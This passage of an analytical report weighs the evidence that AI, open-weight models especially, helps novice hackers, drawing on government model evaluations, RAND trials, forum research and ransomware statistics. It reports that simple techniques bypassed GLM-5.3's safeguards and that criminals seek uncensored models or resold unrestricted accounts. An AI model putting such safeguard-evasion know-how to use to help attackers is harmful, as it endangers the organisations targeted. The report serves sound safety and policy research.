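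Newer open models arrived within weeks of AISI's results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then overtook it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

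Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would have more trouble, because the range has no defenders to notice failed attempts and the attack starts from inside the network.

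Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in the suite that Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes, so open models appear to have improved quickly over the summer.

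Anthropic was more alarmed by GLM-5.3 than Irregular was. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. But Irregular's finding on refusals supports Anthropic's concern, and the American government has called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

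| Who estimated the lag | Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| US government, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
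| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The last two estimates concern the same model but differ by two or three months, which suggests how imprecise such figures are. All the estimates could also be too low. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare their models for public tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's general estimate, it would rise from four months to nearly eight. However, outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is. AISI used outside hosts and thinks its results slightly underestimate what open models can do.

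A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because a model four months behind can be far weaker when closed models improve quickly. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

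Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. His point is strongest for badly maintained organisations, which novices also have the best chance of breaking into.

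### From a file to an attack

Most of the models in the lag estimates are not the ones people run at home. A compressed model needs roughly half a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters, so an uncensored model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. Of the models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Each would need about 350 gigabytes when compressed.

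The smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash, has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes. A programmer who blogs as jyn roughly estimates in *a year to fix security* that the hardware for a Flash model costs $5,000 to $15,000. That would be a lot of money for a beginner who expects to earn a few hundred dollars from fraud, but an established gang could easily afford it.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. On that basis, someone with a good gaming computer in late 2026 may be able to run a model close to the best of late 2025. But Epoch measured general ability, and small models may be further behind on long attacks.

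Novices who can't afford the hardware can rent it, or pay a company that hosts the model. Hosted models are cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a company that hosts a model can see the requests and close the account, as OpenAI or Anthropic can. A novice therefore tends to get either a weak model in private or a strong one on somebody else's machine. Closing an account is less effective than with a closed model, because the customer can go to another company hosting the same model.

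Installing a small model has become easy, and some beginners don't have to install anything. Of the applications on GitHub, 110 connect the model to Telegram, so one person can set it up and others can use it by sending messages.

Getting from a chatbot to an attack is harder, because the model also needs software that turns it into an AI agent. AISI's testers had such software and the skill to use it. Novices can now get the software free, in frameworks such as ARTEX. Attackers' ARTEX installations most often used DeepSeek's models. The files for these models are public, but the attackers may have paid for DeepSeek's online service instead of running their own copies, in which case the company could still cut them off.

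Small errors matter more when a model has to act on its own. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated one, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72% of the time, but at 95% it will finish only 19% of the time. Agents can notice mistakes and try again, so the real difference is probably smaller. An experienced attacker can also step in when the agent gets stuck, which a novice usually can't do.

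Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at other tasks, and so can compressing it. The British and American institutes tested models as their developers released them, so their scores may be too high for the altered copies that novices download. But the strongest open models barely need altering. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI's testers also got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals with little effort. Somebody who can pay for a hosted copy of such a model may get its full ability without using an uncensored one.

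### Do criminals run their own models?

Security companies that read criminal forums report growing interest in open-weight models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* (2026) finds a lasting shift towards uncensored ones. Forum members accept lower quality because the models run privately, behave predictably and don't depend on a company that might ban the user. Some threads only list and rank uncensored models. ReliaQuest doesn't count how many members run these models, and someone who recommends one may not have used it for a crime.

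Beginners can also get help setting up these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found experienced forum members giving newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. This help makes novices more likely to be able to run such a model, but the substitutes are only chatbots, and the originals did little for the people who paid for them.

ReliaQuest saw strong demand for commercial models on the same forums. OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions. One seller offered such accounts at $140, then raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. A forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. The same seller advertised API keys at 80% off the official price. ReliaQuest could not verify the offers, and some may have been scams. But people don't usually bid up the price of such accounts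 if free open-weight models work just as well.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* (2026) describes a similar market in spring 2026. Two sellers offered cheap access to models including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and buyers quickly showed interest although both sellers were new to the forums. Members asked one another for help with basic set-up, and some advertised for specialists to run AI for them. Sophos describes five criminal tools or services that their promoters linked to AI. One ran entirely on the user's own computer, and two involved Claude. Sophos chose these examples to show the variety on offer and did not test them, so they don't show which kind of model is more common.

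Neither company counted how often attackers chose stolen or resold access over a model of their own. The best-documented attacks mostly involved commercial models. The extortionist and the hacktivist in Anthropic's reports both used Claude, the hacktivist through stolen access. This is partly because Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, while nobody else can see an attacker's requests to a model on their own computer. Amazon found that the attacker in the firewall attacks relied on commercial AI services. This is better evidence, because files on the attacker's own server could have shown signs of a self-run model.

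The forum reviews suggest why. Criminals seem to prefer the better answers of commercial models while they have access, and to turn to open-weight models when refusals and bans become too much trouble. ReliaQuest concludes that even imperfect safeguards are worth having because they push criminals towards weaker models. This protection shrinks as open models catch up. In June 2026, an attacker who switched from the newest closed models to GLM-5.2 would have been using a model four to seven months behind in hacking ability, and no developer could then have taken it away.

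## What controlled tests of novices have found

Controlled trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which allows a comparison that company reports and forum threads can't provide. Few such trials have tested hacking. In what seems to be the largest, novices with chatbots did better than those without, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Four weeks after publishing the trial, the same organisation reported that an AI agent had solved all the trial's challenges for less than $20.

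*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an earlier test of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. A person who did better in the second hour might have gained from the model, from an hour's practice or from an easier challenge, and this design can't separate the three. The non-experts were also hardly beginners, because Meta accepted only people familiar with a Linux terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer.

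### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned a stricter test from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

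The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three complete attack chains of differing difficulty. RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers to compare novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

The share of novices who finished the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For technical participants, it was 5 points higher. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across skill tiers, the gains in completing chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

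Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so RAND's trial can't detect a small gain from chatbots there. It can rule out a large one, such as chatbots bringing a third of the novices through. So in 2025, a person without hacking skills who had a leading chatbot and eight hours still could not carry out a moderately difficult attack.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Help at the start can raise the number who finish. In an invented example, 20 of 40 novices without AI get past the first question and half of those finish, making 10. With AI, 34 of 40 get past the first question and again half finish, making 17. The share who finish rises by about 18 percentage points, although AI helped no one after the first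 question.

If the help works that way, chatbots mostly increase the number of beginners who keep going. This could matter a lot outside a trial if beginners often give up quickly, as the short-lived accounts on Dread may suggest.

AI also seemed to make novices faster. Those who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither result was statistically significant. The comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would have made the AI group look slower, and the real speedup could be larger than 2.2 times.

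Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people) met refusals, and 40% of those (about 16) had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore tested chatbots with working safeguards, and the gains might have been larger with an equally capable uncensored model. Volunteers may also give up sooner after a refusal than criminals who expect to make money.

### How much can an 18-point gain prove?

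An 18-point gain could be luck when the groups are small. Suppose each group has 40 novices, and every novice has a 50% chance of finishing with or without AI. The typical random error in the difference between the groups is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 11 points. Researchers usually allow for about twice that, or 22 points, because luck produces a larger gap only about one time in 20. An observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 40.

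The group size of 40 is an assumption, but a plausible one, since a trial of 157 people in which half were novices would have about 39 in each group. The margin depends on the size of the groups and on how many people succeed:

| Novices in each group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Plausible range for the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 41% | 59% | −9 to 45 points |
| 40 | 41% | 59% | −4 to 40 points |
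| 40 | 5% | 23% | 3 to 33 points |
| 120 | 41% | 59% | 6 to 30 points |

With 40 people per group, a gain from 5% to 23% would barely count as statistically significant, and only because results near zero vary less by chance. Whether an 18-point gain is significant can therefore depend on how hard the task is.

A trial with 40 novices per group would miss a real 18-point gain more than 60% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 120 novices per group, or 240 in total, which is more than the number of people in RAND's entire trial. The lack of a significant uplift here therefore doesn't show that there was no uplift, and the best single estimate for novices on the easiest chain is still an 18-point gain.

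The evidence that novices gained more than technical people is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical people gained 5, a difference of 13, but both figures have random error. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the pattern may reflect the way AI has narrowed skill differences in other studies.

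### One step further with AI-written code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied smaller attacks that a novice might realistically try. They wrote eight tasks that needed few resources, had experts check the steps in each, and tested ten AI models from mid-2025 on them. Most of the models wrote working code. They rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even though they recognised the danger in a separate test.

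This seems to conflict with RAND's trial, in which half of the AI users met refusals. The results probably differ because the tasks in *Script Kiddie Uplift* were already divided into steps, while RAND's novices had to decide what to ask. If so, a test that divides up the work for participants makes AI look more useful to novices than it would be in practice.

Che and colleagues also ran a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (plausible range 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference, one group or the other would still do better in at least seven tasks about 7% of the time by chance.

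A second analysis, which treated each task as a single result, found no statistically significant effect. It estimated that a randomly chosen person with AI-written code would do better than one without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The plausible range was 46% to 72%. Che and colleagues reasonably attribute the lack of significance to the small number of tasks. But the same problem limits any conclusion about whether AI helps with attacks in general, because eight tasks are a small sample of all possible attacks.

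Getting one step further is also less than a successful attack, since someone who stops after four of five steps has stolen nothing. Steps are easier to measure than completed attacks, because every attempt yields a number and few fail completely, but counting them can show a clear gain even when the number of victims would stay the same. RAND counted completed chains, which is closer to what victims care about, and found a smaller gain.

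The weakest participants seemed to gain most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap with the top performers. Part of that gain could be chance, because people who scored badly when they were tired or drew a task that didn't suit them would probably do better the next time without any help. RAND's trial leans the same way, which gives some reason to think that chatbots help novices more than they help skilled people, but neither study establishes it.

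### What an agent did with the same challenges

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave its earlier challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, running the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers made simple requests that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

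Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve challenges that nearly all the human participants failed in 2025. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. They also point out that script kiddies no longer need other people's attack code, because an agent can write it on demand.

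The test does not fully support these conclusions, because RAND researchers ran the agent and no novice took part. The researchers may have needed no hacking knowledge, but they knew what the challenges were, that each had a solution, and what to do when a program hung. A beginner might choose an impossible target, stop the agent too soon, or believe a false report of success. Avoiding these mistakes is probably easier than learning to hack, and a chatbot can help with some of them, but nobody measured how many beginners they would stop.

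There was also no security team to notice a strange login or shut the attacker out. The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text that proves they got in. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, and warn that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone can't measure. Good defenders would probably reduce the agent's success considerably, but badly maintained organisations often have nobody watching for intruders.

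In one of the successes, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. The low cost of at least part of the test may therefore depend on the order in which the models ran. Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour would let agents exploit break-ins that the victim had only partly cleaned up.

### Helping a person and doing the task for them

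The two RAND results are compatible because in the trial a person did the work with advice from a chatbot, while in the retest the AI did the work and a person watched. Uplift can be small when AI advises novices and very large when it acts for them. A halt trigger could be worded to include or exclude either kind of uplift.

When a person carries out a chatbot's advice, every step has another chance of error. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the AI chooses the right action 95% of the time, and a novice carries out correct advice properly 85% of the time. The novice completes all ten steps about 12% of the time. An agent that chose actions equally well and carried them out without error would succeed about 60% of the time. In this example, removing the person raises the success rate far more than a better-informed chatbot could.

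In a biology study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons. The novices with AI did better, but the models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting full use of what the models could do.

In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), security writer Bruce Schneier calls today's AI a "universal adviser" and worries that anyone can now get good advice on doing harm. RAND's trial partly eases that worry, since nearly all the novices were unable to finish a hard attack even with excellent advice. The retest strengthens the worry, because an agent doesn't need the user to understand the advice. Schneier also claims that small open models are as good as the leading closed ones, but AISI's tests contradict this, at least for hacking.

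Some of the difference must also come from the newer models. The trial's newest models came out in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and AI's hacking ability improved quickly in those six months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a common test of hacking ability, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with the sharpest improvement in the second half of 2025.

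AISI measures progress by the length of hacking task a model can complete alone, judged by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length models could manage with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that could handle a one-hour task in August would handle one of about 2.4 hours in February. That would be enough to solve a challenge just out of reach, but it seems too little to explain the whole change from near-universal failure to complete success.

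RAND changed the models and removed the human at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. An easy test would be to run the August 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. If the models solved most of the challenges, they already had the ability during the trial, but the participants could not get the models to use it.

Agents also let novices make up for some of their lack of skill by paying for more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks, and found that they got further when given more computing power. AISI saw no sign of a limit, but each doubling of computing power added only about the same amount of progress, so each further step costs more than the last.

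There is less evidence on whether novices can direct an agent well. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a free AI agent framework on problems from a national hacking contest. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each, which Schachner considers potentially useful for learning, though she also raises concerns about trust in the AI and dependence on it. One student can't show how novices in general would do. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that an attacker who gave AI agents vague instructions broke into at least 14 companies.

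Hacking contests suggest that AI agents help skilled people most. Hack The Box, which runs such contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. In RAND's trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more.

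The contest teams chose whether to use AI, which makes the comparison unreliable. At a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, while the teams that might have needed help mostly did not. If strong teams adopt agents first, teams with agents will look better even when the agents add little. Still, both patterns could be real, because the contests involved agents and the trials involved chatbots or AI-written code. An expert may get more from an agent by choosing its targets and checking its work, while a beginner may get more from a chatbot that explains the basics.

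### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers often argue about "uplift" without saying who gets it or what it is measured against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating four things: the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. RAND's trial estimated the effect of 2025 chatbots on completing hacking challenges, for novices and technical people, compared with no AI. No trial has yet estimated the effect of a current AI agent on breaking into a defended system, for people who can't program, compared with the internet and the ready-made tools that criminals sell.

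A trial of novices using AI agents would need at least three groups. According to PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of research papers, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. RAND has tested people alone, people with chatbots, and an agent working almost alone, but its two publications include no novices with agents. If novices with an agent did as well as the agent alone, their lack of skill would no longer protect potential victims. If they did much worse, running the agent would still take some skill, and the trial could show where they got stuck.

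A fourth group could use an agent built on an uncensored open-weight model. Comparing that group's results with those of the group using a commercial agent would show how much of the help would remain if developers improved their safeguards or closed accounts.

The challenges should be new, because a model may have seen published solutions during training. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a useful example, a 24-hour contest at a university in which 41 people worked with an AI assistant and autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges. The researchers recorded every exchange between the people and the assistant. With records like these, researchers could tell whether a novice who failed had asked the wrong question, misunderstood a good answer or received a bad one.

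Recruiting real novices is getting harder. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competition for learners. Since 2023, and especially in 2026, scores have bunched together and people have solved challenges much faster than earlier trends predicted. The study also found early signs that learners were leaving AI agents to work unsupervised. A good contest score is therefore weaker evidence of a person's own skill than it used to be, so researchers would have to test volunteers under supervision before the trial.

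*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of language models' help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study recruited more people than RAND did. It invited over 7,000, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable "red teams" (participants who play the attacker) remained after checks. But the study divided these among four kinds of weapon and three groups, so each combination had an average of about 44, hardly more than the 40 in the example above.

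A trial of agents may not need so many people, because the retest suggests that the effect could be very large, and large effects are much easier to detect. If one of ten novices succeeded without AI and eight of ten succeeded with an agent, luck would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. Twenty people and the existing RAND challenges would be enough to check whether novices can use an agent as easily as Sperisen and colleagues believe. Researchers would need hundreds of people only if agents helped just a little.

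Adding defenders would make the trial slower and more expensive, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. To address this, the trial could use several levels of defence, from an unattended network with old software to one with a professional team on duty. Novices might succeed often against the unattended network and almost never against the professionals. Readers would learn much more about likely victims from those two results than from one average.

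The trial would also have to be quick. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that human studies are hard to run well and can take months. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and by the time the results came out in May, the newest models in the trial were about nine months old. At the rate of improvement AISI reports, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would have grown almost fourfold in those nine months. Researchers could keep the challenges and rules fixed and repeat a small trial whenever a much stronger model appears. They could reuse the results from the group without AI, because new models don't change what people can do without them.

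## Whether AI use shows up in attacks and losses

The number of victims is rising, and by most counts 2026 is the worst year yet for ransomware. This is what we would expect if AI had turned many novices into capable attackers, but the organisations that count attacks rarely learn how skilled the attackers were. Among the best-known counts, only the FBI's includes a figure for crimes involving AI, and that figure depends on whether victims mention AI.

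### Counting ransomware victims

Ransomware gangs run "leak sites", where they name victims and threaten to publish stolen data, and security companies count the names. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that Check Point counted a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026. For the same quarter a year earlier, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) gave an average of 535 a month, or about 1,600 in total, so the count rose by roughly 75% in a year. But the total fell by 12% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

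Other companies counted different numbers of victims for the same record quarter. Comparitech found 2,627 (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026). Nord Security found 2,894 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, 2026). ZeroFox found at least 2,381 (Help Net Security, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, 2026). The highest total is 22% above the lowest, so comparing different companies' counts across quarters could show a large rise or fall that never happened.

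The victim names come from criminals, who have reasons to exaggerate. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns that such counts may include old, duplicated or disputed victims. One gang, DeadLock, apparently posted a batch of older cases in July. Comparitech had confirmation for only 247 of the 2,627 victims in its count, though many real victims probably never speak publicly.

The number of victims listed on leak sites can also rise without any extra attacks, because gangs mostly list victims who refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 organisations in each of two years. In the first year 40 pay and the gangs list the other 60. In the second only 28 pay, so the gangs list 72, which is 20% more.

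Victims' reports of ransomware have grown more slowly than gangs' claims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 3,611 ransomware complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 14% from 3,156 the year before. The number of victims that gangs claimed worldwide rose by about 50%. The complaints are mostly American and leave out cases that organisations report directly to FBI field offices, so the true growth could be between the two figures or outside them.

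### New gangs and old hands

Check Point counted 117 ransomware brands in the third quarter, 42 of which had never claimed a victim before. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite saw 61 new groups in the year to March 2026. We would expect roughly this if AI were helping novices enter the field.

However, the security company NCC Group warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) that the new brands may include people who used to work for other gangs. The Gentlemen, which went from 40 victims in the last quarter of 2025 to 383 in the third quarter of 2026, seems to be an example. Nord Security believes that the gang's founder ran one of the best crews working for Qilin, a rival gang, until a dispute over money. He then recruited former colleagues by offering them 90% of each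 ransom. One of the year's largest increases therefore probably came from a pay dispute among professionals.

The security companies disagree about what is driving the rise. NCC Group links October's 1,049 claimed attacks to AI that finds flaws quickly. Nord Security thinks that police operations had made 2025 unusually quiet, and that gangs now reach more victims because many steal data without locking files. It also found that gangs get in much as before, through stolen passwords, missing second login checks and unpatched software. That doesn't rule out AI, which mostly helps attackers exploit such weaknesses faster. Lists of victims can't settle the disagreement because they include almost no information about how the attacks were carried out.

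### More attacks, about the same money

Ransom payments are harder to fake than names on a leak site. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reports in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million of 2024. The fall may not be real, because Chainalysis expects to find more payments for 2025, as it did for 2024. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, about the same as its first estimate for 2025.

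So gangs claimed about 50% more victims but earned about the same. Only 28% of victims paid, which Chainalysis calls potentially the lowest share ever. This may be because defenders have better backups and respond faster, or because many of the newer attackers aren't very good. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* describes a scattered market of small operations, many using malware so badly designed that victims can recover their files without paying. This is perhaps the clearest sign of low-skill attackers in any of the statistics. But police broke up the big gangs that used to supply better tools, which would lead to amateurish malware with or without AI.

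Criminals called access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others, and their prices have also fallen. Darkweb IQ, a company whose data Chainalysis uses, found that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the drop to AI-assisted tools and a large supply of passwords stolen by malware, and notes that much of the cheap access is of limited use. Powerful administrator logins still cost about $8,000, according to ZeroFox. A novice in 2026 can therefore buy more than a novice in 2023 could, even without personally using AI. Anyone who compares novices before and after ChatGPT and credits AI advice with the whole difference will overstate its effect.

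Payments are also a poor measure of harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, mostly through halted production. The FBI's figure for American ransomware losses that year is only $32 million, because it normally excludes lost business and many victims report no loss.

### Do attackers exploit flaws faster?

Verizon's annual study of data breaches seems to show that AI is helping attackers. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, which overtook stolen logins as the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon also says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

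Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* wrongly treat the 31% as breaches related to AI. The figure covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon describes AI's main impact more modestly as "currently operational", a phrase Reuters quotes. In the data on banned accounts that Guru and colleagues shared with Verizon, attackers used AI overwhelmingly for common methods.

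The 31% is a share of breaches, so it can rise even if attackers are no more active. If companies block more stolen logins, flaws account for a larger share of the remaining breaches. Companies have also become slower at fixing flaws, with the typical time to apply a fix growing by 11 days, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) by Tenable, which contributes data to the study. theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026) reports that organisations faced 50% more critical flaws than before. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives the data period as November 2024 to October 2025, which ended before most of the AI agents discussed in earlier sections appeared.

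Google's security teams measure the speed of exploitation more directly, by averaging the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw. This average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud (2026) estimates that it was minus 7 days in 2025, meaning attacks began on average a week before the fix was released.

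A few long-running spying campaigns can make the average time from fix to attack negative. If criminals attack nine flaws 3 days after each is fixed, and spies use a tenth for 97 days before its fix, the average is (9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the fix. Google's figure, given in a discussion of espionage groups, comes from Mandiant (2026), whose metrics cover its own investigations of targeted attacks. Most of these attackers are experts, so a fall in the average is weak evidence about novices, who usually depend on flaws that someone else has already explained.

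Rapid7 (2026) counts the newly published serious flaws that attackers are confirmed to have exploited. The count rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. This measure is closer to what matters for novices, since a published and exploited flaw is soon added to shared tools. However, the count depends on somebody noticing the attacks, and it includes flaws that only one expert has exploited.

### Phishing and fraud

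Sending a deceptive email has never required much technical skill, but it does require a believable message, which language models are good at writing. The evidence that AI helps is therefore stronger for phishing and fraud than for breaking into computer systems, and it includes a measured effect.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Of those who received ordinary, untargeted phishing, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. It was 56% when a person helped the AI.

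A novice who would otherwise send untargeted emails would get 4.5 times as many clicks with the AI, 54% instead of 12%. An expert would get no more clicks but would save time. With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true click rate could be about 28 points higher or lower than the experts', but the gap between the AI and untargeted emails is too large to be luck. The experiment measured only clicks, and a fraudster still has to turn a click into money. The researchers also built the system themselves, so a beginner might have done worse with the same model.

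The result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose participants found phishing emails written by chatbots easier to spot than older ones written by people. Lin's chatbot emails came from criminal chatbots in 2023 and weren't tailored to the reader. Participants also knew they were looking for phishing. If tailoring explains the difference, AI helps attackers mainly by researching each victim, which used to take too long to do for thousands of people.

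The FBI's AI figures also point towards fraud. In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that mention AI. It found 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime | All complaints in 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Impersonating a business by email | 24,768 | 135 | $30 million |
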